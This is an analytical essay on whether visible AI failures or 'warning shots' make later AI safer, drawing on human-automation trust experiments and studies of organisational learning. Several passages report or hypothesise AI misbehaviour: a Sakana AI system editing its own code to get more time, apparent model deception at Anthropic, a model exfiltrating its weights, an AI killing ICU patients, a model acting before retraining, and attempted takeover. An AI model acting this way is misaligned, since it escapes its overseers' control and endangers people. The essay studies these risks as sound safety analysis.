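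On this account, people are right to dismiss a threat from a chatbot that is too weak to act on it. They go wrong only when they carry that dismissal over to more capable systems, which may be able to act on their threats.

The misreading argument is hard to test because a critic can call any calm reaction a misreading, even one that turns out to be right. Yudkowsky and Soares count several early incidents as warnings that the world ignored, including one in which a research system built by Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. They also admit that nobody knows whether the models in such cases were deceiving anyone or only playing the part of a rogue AI. That uncertainty makes it harder to blame the public for reacting calmly.

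In an earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky suggests that people also fail to act because they watch each other. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Yudkowsky reports that students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If the students had acted independently, each with a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups.

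Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, yet people hesitate at the smoke and walk out at the alarm. Yudkowsky says people hesitate because they are afraid of "looking foolish", and that the alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks no event will do the same for AGI.

His essay is about signs that AGI is near, so it supports the misreading argument only indirectly. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. An AI that tries to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, while an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if everybody had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as fire alarms but never agreed on any of them, and AI systems have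 passed them all without general alarm.

The smoke experiment can also support the view that visible failures make later AI safer. A famous AI failure is public, so each person knows that others have seen it too, which may make it work as an alarm. That depends on how the others react. If they laugh, they discourage action, as the actors did in the smoky room. The result from eight groups of students who had a few minutes to decide is also weak evidence about how people will respond to AI failures, since people have years to discuss AI and can ask each other what they think.

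### Misdirection

Even a disaster that people take seriously can lead them to the wrong conclusion. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died. It kills several thousand people in different hospitals by different methods. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some may argue about whether the patients should have been on life support.

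The story is invented, and investigators might work faster than it assumes. But *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives a reason to think people could disagree about the cause even after a good investigation. Political groups now get their news through different algorithms and to some extent live in different realities, so they may not hear the same account of what happened.

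People may also identify AI as the cause and respond by building more of it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a more intelligent one. Both replies could be sincere and might even reduce the risk of another such attack, but they would do nothing about the danger that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI too intelligent for people to control.

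Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their historical example. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous. Nobody has settled whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. They wrote in August 2025 that such research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the subject had become so political that it might now be harder to deal with. This overstates their case a little, since they add in a note that the United States seemed inclined by then to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research, which is a partial, though late, response.

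A misdirected response can also favor caution. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could likewise use a small disaster caused by a much weaker AI to justify one. The response to a shock depends a good deal on who has a plan ready, and those people may want more AI or less.

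People can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure for technical reasons. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI developers, who can't say what made a model misbehave and retrain it until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

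Short's objection to Wildavsky about the need for theory applies here too. Retraining can make the original failure much rarer, but it gives developers little idea whether a different kind of model, or the same model in a different job, will fail for the same reason.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence listed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to be useful. It must be *likely* to happen, and *timely* enough for a response to prevent the larger danger. It must be *visceral*, so that it makes an impression, and *sudden*, so that people don't gradually get used to it. It must be *unexpected*, because an event that everyone predicted changes nobody's mind. People must *attribute* it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It must cause a *backlash* against AI development. A worked-out policy *response* must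 also be available, along with people in a position to promote it.

The researchers left the last condition out of their assessments because it depends on preparation, not on the event itself. They applied the other seven to several possible disasters, including a pandemic started with the help of AI and an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies. The table summarises their reasoning on those two.

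| Condition | Pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since AI already helps more people to develop dangerous pathogens | Plausible, since attackers already use AI agents against other targets |
| Timely | Doubtful, since society might be too busy with the disease to restrain AI | Plausible, since capable agents already exist |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
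| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's part in it is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful, since even the origin of a pathogen is hard to prove | Likely, since AI agents leave signs such as inhuman speed |
| Backlash | Doubtful, since AI would help to fight the disease | Doubtful, since AI would help with defence |

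Past cyberattacks support their view of what makes an impression. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, and the White House became involved because of the fuel shortage.

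The likely response to an attack with AI is also easy to predict, because such an attack has already happened. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an operation in which an AI agent did most of the hacking. The company said it would keep developing such models because the abilities that make them dangerous also make them crucial for defence.

The researchers may be wrong to doubt that people would attribute a pandemic to AI. They reason that scientists might never prove where the pathogen came from, but their own condition requires only that people believe AI was involved. Many people hold firm views on the origin of COVID without proof, and they could do the same about AI. However, such a belief would probably divide people along political lines and so make a common response less likely.

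They make the opposite mistake with cyberattacks. They argue that attackers are practically certain to use AI in the next attack on infrastructure, which may well be true. But people also have to find out that AI was used, and one of their own examples shows that this can take time. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and when they wrote, nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part.

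What counts as success also depends on which danger one fears. Someone who fears more attacks on water supplies should be pleased if a cyberattack leads to better defences, with or without AI. On this list the same outcome counts as a failure, because it doesn't slow the development of superintelligence. That is a demanding test, since a lesson about criminals with AI tools has to carry over and restrain the development of systems that might act against everyone. An event that fails this test can still make AI safer in the ordinary sense.

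The number of conditions also makes failure look more likely. If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would have only about a 6% chance of meeting all eight. But the conditions aren't independent. A very destructive attack, for example, is also more likely to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Not every condition seems strictly necessary either, since people may eventually act on a danger that has grown gradually and that everyone expected.

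### Several small warnings instead of one

If there are ten independent events, each with a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. If people get used to such events, so that each has half the chance of the one before, that falls to about 11%. A series of minor failures can therefore have a large effect or very little, depending on whether each one makes people more or less alert to the next.

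*Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 newsletter post, argues that visible failures make people more alert. It holds that most people are inattentive to the risks of AI rather than indifferent to them, so anything that draws their attention helps, including lesser events such as the Hugging Face incident. The post reports that concern has been growing for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. This is one person's impression, but it counts against the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in August 2025.

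The newsletter post also argues that no catastrophe is needed, because governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. The precedent is awkward because the governments that first understood the danger were also the first to build the bomb. One reader replied that most people form such beliefs emotionally, and suggested vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real disaster.

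Kokotajlo's argument that an AI would either be too weak to alarm anyone or strong enough to win also looks less convincing than it did in 2020. It works best if ability is a single scale from harmless to unstoppable. Today's systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might misjudge its limits, attempt something drastic and fail in public. Developers also replace their models often. A model that expected retraining to change its aims would have a reason to act before it was ready, unless it thought it could pass those aims on to its successor.

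In a similar online debate, another participant gave rough odds for such failures, assuming that AI improves gradually and that nobody solves the problem first. The participant put the chance of deceptive behaviour that does some damage, mostly to a company's reputation, at 95%, and the chance of acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement, at 90%. Major damage that would be huge news got 60%, and a failed attempt to take over the world got 20%, though the participant admitted that the last figure mostly reflected a refusal to rule anything out. Even so, someone who accepts these odds should expect many visible failures before a catastrophe, and should worry more about how people interpret them.

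### Preparing people in advance

Most of the sceptics think people can prepare for a warning. The campaigner who imagined the intensive-care deaths says a warning shot works when people already know what information would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly when it arrives, and can see what to do next. For this campaigner, ChatGPT was such a warning because it could hold a conversation, which many people had thought computers couldn't do. The campaigner soon left another career to work for a pause in AI development.

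This can still fit with the condition that a warning must be unexpected, if people know beforehand what an event would mean and are then surprised that it has happened so soon. The same event may not move someone who never had an opinion on what computers could do.

It is hard to agree beforehand on what a failure would mean. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor proposes catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. They concede that this could come too late and that more innocent-looking cases wouldn't persuade anyone. The campaigner for a pause complains that safety researchers used to treat deception by a model as a reason to stop everything. When an experiment at Anthropic seemed to show it, the researchers argued over whether it was the behaviour they had meant.

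Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven M. Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describe in IST's *Q&A* (2026) their proposed framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting them to policymakers. If officials receive such reports regularly, they can compare a new incident with earlier ones instead of judging it by how alarming or funny it looks in the news. A record of what earlier systems had done would also make misdirection harder. However, the reports can cover only what somebody has detected, so they would not by themselves reveal the flaws that remain hidden after three generations of repairs.

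## Experiments on trust after a machine's error or a near miss

If early failures teach caution, people who see a machine fail should check it more, and should keep checking after it has worked well for a while. If the sceptics are right, they will relax once it works well again, or watch for a repeat of that error and miss a different one. Psychologists have tested such predictions since the early 1990s, at first with simulated cockpits and control rooms.

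In this research, *complacency* means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants. Trust alone doesn't make a person complacent. For example, it's sensible to trust a pocket calculator without ever checking it, but probably not a new medical chatbot.

### Watching a machine that seldom surprises

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected some malfunctions, and they had to spot the rest. For some people, the routine detected a constant share, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

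After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. This difference did not depend on whether the automation was good or bad. The result fits poorly with the simplest version of the hopeful view, because a steadily poor routine gives people plenty of failures to learn from. Frequent failures apparently don't keep people alert if the rate never changes.

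The effect disappeared when people had nothing else to do, and they caught the routine's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found the same pattern across many studies. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. People usually hand work to an AI system so that they can do something else, which is when they monitor it worst.

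As machines improve, people also see fewer errors that remind them to check. If someone asks an AI system 20 questions a week and 10% of its answers are wrong, the chance of a week without an error is about 12%. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 82%. But the need for checking may be growing, since a check is worth making when the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the effort of checking. If errors become ten times rarer while people use the system for work in which each error does a hundred times as much harm, every check becomes ten times more valuable. A person whose caution depends on having recently seen an error will then check less, even though checking has become more valuable.

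### Failures met in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) comes close to directly testing whether failures make people vigilant. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and dropped one who ignored the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check both its monitoring and its diagnoses by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had two minor tasks to keep them busy.

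The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenters gave them feedback to make sure they knew what had happened. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly in training.

In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

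| | Met missed alarms in training | Received only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge readings requested per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to catch the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to catch the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The first two rows are good evidence for the hopeful view. Both groups knew that the aid could fail, but those who had experienced a failure checked about a third more often and were far less likely to miss the first fault. A warning from the experimenter mostly did not change what people did.

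The third row shows that students who had received only a warning caught up with the others after one failure in the test, but most of them missed a fault first. Missing a fault is harmless in a simulation but could kill the crew of a real spacecraft. People who favor learning from failure therefore have to say where the failure should happen, and this experiment supports planned failures in training at least as strongly as unplanned ones in use.

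The last row is the most troubling because students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault were no less likely to believe it when it named the wrong fault. The lesson did not transfer from alarms to diagnoses, even though the same aid showed both on the same screen. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group in which trainees met wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to the gauges while the aid gave no alarm.

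Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because people who can tell a machine's reliable functions from its unreliable ones trust it intelligently. They recommend that training include failures of every function. That is practical for an aid with two functions, but people use a chatbot for so many purposes that no trainer could stage a failure of each.

The groups were very small (the 18% in the table is two people out of 11), so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest amount of transfer. It rules out only a large effect like the one on missed alarms.

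A larger experiment better shows how long the lesson lasts. In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 88 engineering students were in charge of a similar life-support system. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The students could catch the error by checking a few gauges.

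Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The early failure seems to have cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%, though the comparison depends on only 11 mistakes.

Manzey and colleagues also asked the students in the longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students who had seen the failure continued to check more thoroughly for the whole session, looking at 97.4% of the gauge readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI may therefore be misleading, because the trust people report may not match how thoroughly they check its output.

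This experiment is the best evidence here that a lesson from a failure can outlast the distrust the failure causes. But the experiment lasted about two hours, and the second failure was of the same type as the first, so it did not test whether the lesson carries over to other types of failure.

### Looking without seeing

People may miss an error even when they check. In a separate experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the students who worked on the same fault without an aid, 93% identified it correctly, so the readings were clear enough, and the aid's wrong answer made people worse at interpreting them.

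The students who caught the error spent longer on each gauge when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues stopped the larger experiment immediately after the final diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Six of the 11 who had followed the wrong advice had not checked everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low.

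An employer who checked the computer's log would have concluded that these people had done their job. This is a problem for any safety rule that requires a person to review an AI system's output, because the rule can ensure that somebody opens the document but not that they would notice a mistake in it.

The 2010 review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent this bias towards a machine's advice. The experiments in Berlin are consistent with that, because early experience of failure reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Two of the 44 students who had that experience still followed the wrong diagnosis.

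### Abandoning the better forecaster

In these simulations, more checking nearly always helped. People can also react to a failure by giving up on the machine, which may be a mistake if the alternative is worse.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to play the part of a university admissions officer. Participants saw details of real applicants to a business school and predicted how well each had done there, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. First, participants watched 15 practice predictions by the model, made 15 themselves, did both, or did neither. After each practice prediction, they saw the applicant's actual percentile. Then they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

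The model forecast better than the participants did, and its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

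The effect also appeared in a task where the model was much more accurate than people. In two online experiments with 410 and 1,036 participants, people estimated where each American state ranked by number of departing air passengers. The model was wrong by about four places on average and people by more than eight. Participants who had watched the model were still less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the result was similar in another experiment where people chose between the model and a stranger.

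In the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model's do better. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their main comparison with only these people. The effect remained in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the fourth, the smaller of the two online experiments, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model. At first they knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, and then they found that it missed by more than 20 percentiles on average. But they wrongly failed to lose as much confidence in themselves, even though their own errors were larger. Seeing the model fail changed their behaviour in a way that cost them money.

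Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that Dietvorst's experiments measure the effect of seeing an algorithm err, which is narrower than the general dislike of algorithms they are often cited to prove. They also argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings are compatible. In most of Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model than in themselves.

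Reliance also depends on things that have little to do with accuracy. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A developer could therefore try to win users back after an embarrassing failure by letting them adjust the system's output slightly, without fixing the fault.

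### The same record in a different order

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI classifier had supposedly labelled. Some participants imagined they were looking for military threats, and others imagined they were protecting children from harmful social media posts. Some people in the study saw no errors, while the rest saw one false alarm, in which the classifier labelled something harmless as dangerous. This error was either mild or severe, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

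The participants then rated their trust in the classifier on a scale of one to five. Their ratings averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one. Most of the difference came from the military scenario, where people who saw a late, severe error rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media scenario, the gap was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant.

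The severity of an error is a fair reason to trust a system less, because severe errors do more harm, but when the error occurs in a session is a much poorer reason. For everyone who saw an error, the classifier got 13 out of 14 images right, so the order should not have mattered unless people believed the classifier was getting worse. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect of timing on trust by arranging for a session to end well.

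The order of errors and successes matters for early release too, because developers hope an early failure will be followed by a long run of successes. One participant who saw an error in the first image said the classifier went from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another, who also saw the only error first, said the later successes meant nothing, because the system could make serious mistakes and people should always check it. An average rating can't show how many people regained trust and how many remained cautious.

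The effects were also small. Freel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, but their test statistic implies about 0.01, meaning that severity explained roughly 1% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain. They measured trust once and did not let participants rely on the classifier or check it. In the Berlin experiments, trust recovered but checking did not decline, so a drop in trust ratings does not necessarily mean more caution.

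### Less trust is not better calibration

*Trust calibration* is how closely people's reliance on a system matches its reliability. A failure that lowers trust improves calibration only if people trusted the system too much before and don't end up trusting it too little. Even then, they may accept the system's wrong answers and reject its correct ones.

In this invented example, an AI assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. Eight of the errors are among the 20 answers that cite a source. Checking an answer always reveals whether it is right. The table compares three users.

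| User | Answers accepted unchecked | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Distrusts AI and rejects 30 answers at random | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Checks every answer that cites a source | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The distrustful user avoids three errors but is no better at recognising one, and has to answer the 30 rejected questions without help. A user who gets 95% of those right ends up with 8.5 errors on average instead of ten. At 70%, the average rises to 16, and the user would have done better to trust the machine completely. Dietvorst's participants likewise gave up a good forecaster for a worse one.

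Matching overall trust to overall reliability isn't enough either. A user who accepts 90 of the 100 answers at random matches the assistant's 90% accuracy, but on average still accepts nine of the ten errors. The user who checks citations does well because they know where this assistant tends to go wrong.

The argument that visible failures make people safer depends on people becoming more like the user who checks citations. The students who experienced missed alarms became more like this with alarms, but not with diagnoses. If the assistant's next version cited its sources perfectly but made errors in arithmetic, the user who checks citations would spend as much time checking as before and catch none of the errors.

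Distrust seems to spread more easily than this sort of knowledge. In 2023 Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported that people who hear of one government AI system failing expect other AI systems to fail too, and that they generalise less from one official's mistake to other officials. The evidence is mixed on whether distrust spreads between functions of a single machine. Bahner and colleagues found that it did not, but they cite a 1996 study in which it did.

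If a famous chatbot failure makes people distrust AI systems in general, but they learn to check only for that kind of error, it could put patients off a reliable, unrelated diagnostic tool. It could also leave the chatbot's regular users no better at spotting other kinds of error.

### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

In all these experiments, participants could find out that the machine had been wrong, whereas after a near miss people have to decide whether anything went wrong.

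In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed that people tend to judge near misses as successes. Participants gave similar ratings to a manager whose space project had escaped disaster by luck and one whose project had gone well. People who knew about earlier near misses also felt safer because nothing bad had happened, and they went on to choose riskier options.

In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling, people took fewer precautions when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Both descriptions can be accurate for the same event, so the writer of an incident report has some influence over what readers learn from it.

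For example, when a pharmacist catches a chatbot's wrong dose, the hospital could record that its safeguard worked, or that only the pharmacist prevented harm to the patient. If pharmacists catch nine out of ten such errors, then by the time they have caught nine, there is about a 61% chance that at least one other has reached a patient. A hospital that counted the nine as successes would think its record was improving with every catch, even though each one was evidence that the chatbot was still producing dangerous doses.

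These findings come from people judging hypothetical situations in a few minutes. They don't show whether an organisation that collects near-miss reports and has specialists study them, as airlines do, makes the same mistake.

### When nobody reveals the error

The experimenters made the failures visible by giving participants unusually good feedback. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice prediction. An experimenter told Bahner's trainees when the aid had missed a fault. Freel's participants could look at a picture and see that it was harmless.

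People get no such correction from a failure they don't notice. In Manzey's long sessions, trust rose over the first three half-hours among students who had experienced no early failure, as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Undetected errors would probably have raised trust in the same way.

Students could also check most diagnoses quickly by opening two to four readings, and the gauges clearly showed when a diagnosis was wrong. A chatbot's answer may take an hour to verify, and the user may not know where to look. Even where checking is fairly easy, people often neglect it, as lawyers did when they filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

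These experiments were short and had low stakes. Dietvorst's laboratory participants could earn at most $10 extra, and Manzey's received €70 for taking part. Manzey and colleagues concede that their participants had only a couple of hours to form habits that take months or years to develop at work. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. People may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, but they may also check less after two years of correct answers than they did after 20 correct diagnoses in the laboratory.

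An employer could apply the Berlin results by planting known mistakes in an AI system's output and telling the staff afterwards which ones they had missed. The staff would get feedback that they don't get when failures stay hidden, and nobody would be at risk if the employer removed the mistakes in time. But the employer can plant only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and people trained on missed alarms still believed the wrong diagnosis.

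## Statistics on what organisations learn from accidents

People in the trust experiments worked alone for an hour or two. An airline or a rocket maker can have engineers study one failure full-time for months and record their findings for people who join years later. Organisations might therefore learn from failure better than individuals do.

A falling accident rate does not by itself show that a company learned from its accidents. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures between 1957 and 1960, and 3.8 between 1981 and 1986. But aircraft and airports also improved over those years, so American would probably have become safer even if its managers had learned nothing from its own crashes. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of these improvements, researchers compare many companies over many years.

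### How the studies work

For each company and year, researchers record the accident rate and the number of earlier failures at that company and at others. They then estimate an equation such as

rate this year = a + b × own earlier failures + c × others' earlier failures + effects of size, age and experience

If b is negative, companies with more past failures later have fewer failures than their size, age and experience would predict, which researchers usually take as a sign of learning. Unlike a study of a single accident, this method can show that improvement tends to follow failure across a whole industry, but it can't show what people at the companies did differently.

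Chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a small airline makes 10,000 flights a year and has a constant underlying risk of three accidents per 100,000 departures. It has no accident in about three years out of four, but in a year with an accident, its rate is at least ten per 100,000. The expected rate for the next year is still three, so on average the airline seems to improve by at least 70% after a year with an accident, although its risk has not changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

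Changes in reporting can also look like learning. If a company punishes people who report minor incidents, its count falls and it appears safer. When it starts to pay attention and encourage reports, the count rises and it appears to get worse. Counts also shift when regulators change their methods. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, introduced a computerised surveillance system that substantially increased the number of incidents on record.

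### Airlines and the variety of causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had a total of 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents from 1983 to 1997. They asked whether an airline learns more when its failures have many different causes or the same few.

They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured the variety in each airline's record as

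−Σ P ln P

where P is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose failures all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. They used each airline's previous three years and gave the most weight to the latest.

When an airline's variety score was one standard deviation higher, it went on to have 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of past failures went with a drop of only 0.2, which was no longer statistically significant once the equation included variety across failures. Accidents are hard to conceal, so underreporting is less of a concern in the results for accidents alone. In those results, the same increase in variety went with about 18% fewer accidents.

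An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how this might happen. Within a year, a pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked at them together and found that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time. Correcting that emphasis could prevent accidents unlike either of these, which would be an example of transfer.

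Airlines learned much less from repeated failures of one kind. After accidents with a particular single cause, an airline had fewer accidents with that cause alone, but no fewer accidents with several causes combined. Similarly, students in Berlin who had learned to catch missed alarms still believed wrong diagnoses. If AI developers learn in the same way, they may learn less from thousands of complaints about invented citations than from two different kinds of failure with a common origin, such as a rushed release.

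The airline figures can't establish that variety itself was responsible. An airline needs several failures before it can have a varied record, and the measure of variety was closely correlated with the number of failures (0.82). The 12 largest carriers also gained nothing from variety in their own records. Their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, which could mean that they learned from others, bought better aircraft or faced stricter regulators.

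### Large failures and small ones

The hopeful view of AI failures depends on people learning from minor mistakes, as in Sitkin's strategy of small losses. The best-known evidence against it comes from a study of organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the size of a failure affected how much they learned. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The same summary reports that the organisations learned poorly from small failures and near misses.

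A small failure might teach little because it contains little information, or because nobody studies it. NASA's record suggests that lack of study is the reason. NASA barely investigated when the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam at launch in 2002. After the same kind of event led to the loss of Columbia and its crew in 2003, a commission went through 30,000 documents, although the earlier foam loss had been just as informative. An organisation that investigated small failures as thoroughly as large ones might therefore learn from them, but the statistics describe what organisations usually do.

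In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines whose past failures had been more severe went on to have more failures. Among airlines with simple fleets, however, those with more severe past failures went on to have fewer. A severe accident may make a company learn, but it may also be a sign that the company is dangerous, and the analysis can't fully separate the two.

The finding about large failures still matters for the four-generation example, in which an unfixed flaw causes losses of 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000. If the chance of fixing the flaw is only 5% after each of the two small failures but 80% after the loss of 100, the expected loss is about 141, still much less than the 250 expected from waiting and relying on tests. Early release does better here because society suffers a serious but bearable failure before the catastrophic one. If losses went directly from 10 to 1,000, with no medium-sized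 failure in between, the expected loss would be about 457. People who hope to learn from AI failures may therefore need one that does serious harm, because harmless chatbot errors may not be enough.

### A result that random data can produce

The rocket study, *Failing to Learn?*, also has a statistical problem. It relies on a common form of equation that includes running totals of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied this form to random data from a simulation of 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. There was nothing to learn, yet the equation indicated that past failures made later ones less likely and past successes made them more likely.

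For example, an organisation might have three successes, a failure, two more successes and another failure. The first four attempts all began with no past failures, and only the fourth failed, when the number of past successes was highest. The next three all began with one past failure, and again only the last failed. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, only the last can fail, because a failure raises the count for the next attempt. The equation compares such attempts with each other, so it shows more successes predicting failure and gives past failures the opposite effect to compensate. Running totals also violate an assumption behind the usual significance tests, so chance patterns pass them far too often.

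The false result, that organisations learn from failures and grow careless after successes, closely resembles what Madsen and Desai reported. The resemblance doesn't refute their finding, because a study's adjustments may reduce the problem. For example, they gave older outcomes less weight, which should make the running totals less prone to it. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also lists the airline study among those at risk because it counts past accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan's result on variety doesn't depend directly on that count, but the two measures are so closely related that an error in one could distort the other.

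The paper then analyses 111,719 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. Under the usual equation, hospitals appeared to learn a great deal from patients who died within a day of surgery. But the apparent learning was about twice as large when random deaths replaced the real ones.

A better test measures only whether one patient's death changed the odds for the next. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.1%, whereas it should have fallen if hospitals had learned from the death. Earlier deaths, up to ten operations back, made no clear difference. Two deaths in a row may have had a shared cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff, and a hospital may need months to change a procedure, which this test would miss. Even so, the transplant data contain no direct evidence that hospitals learned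 from their failures.

### How long lessons last

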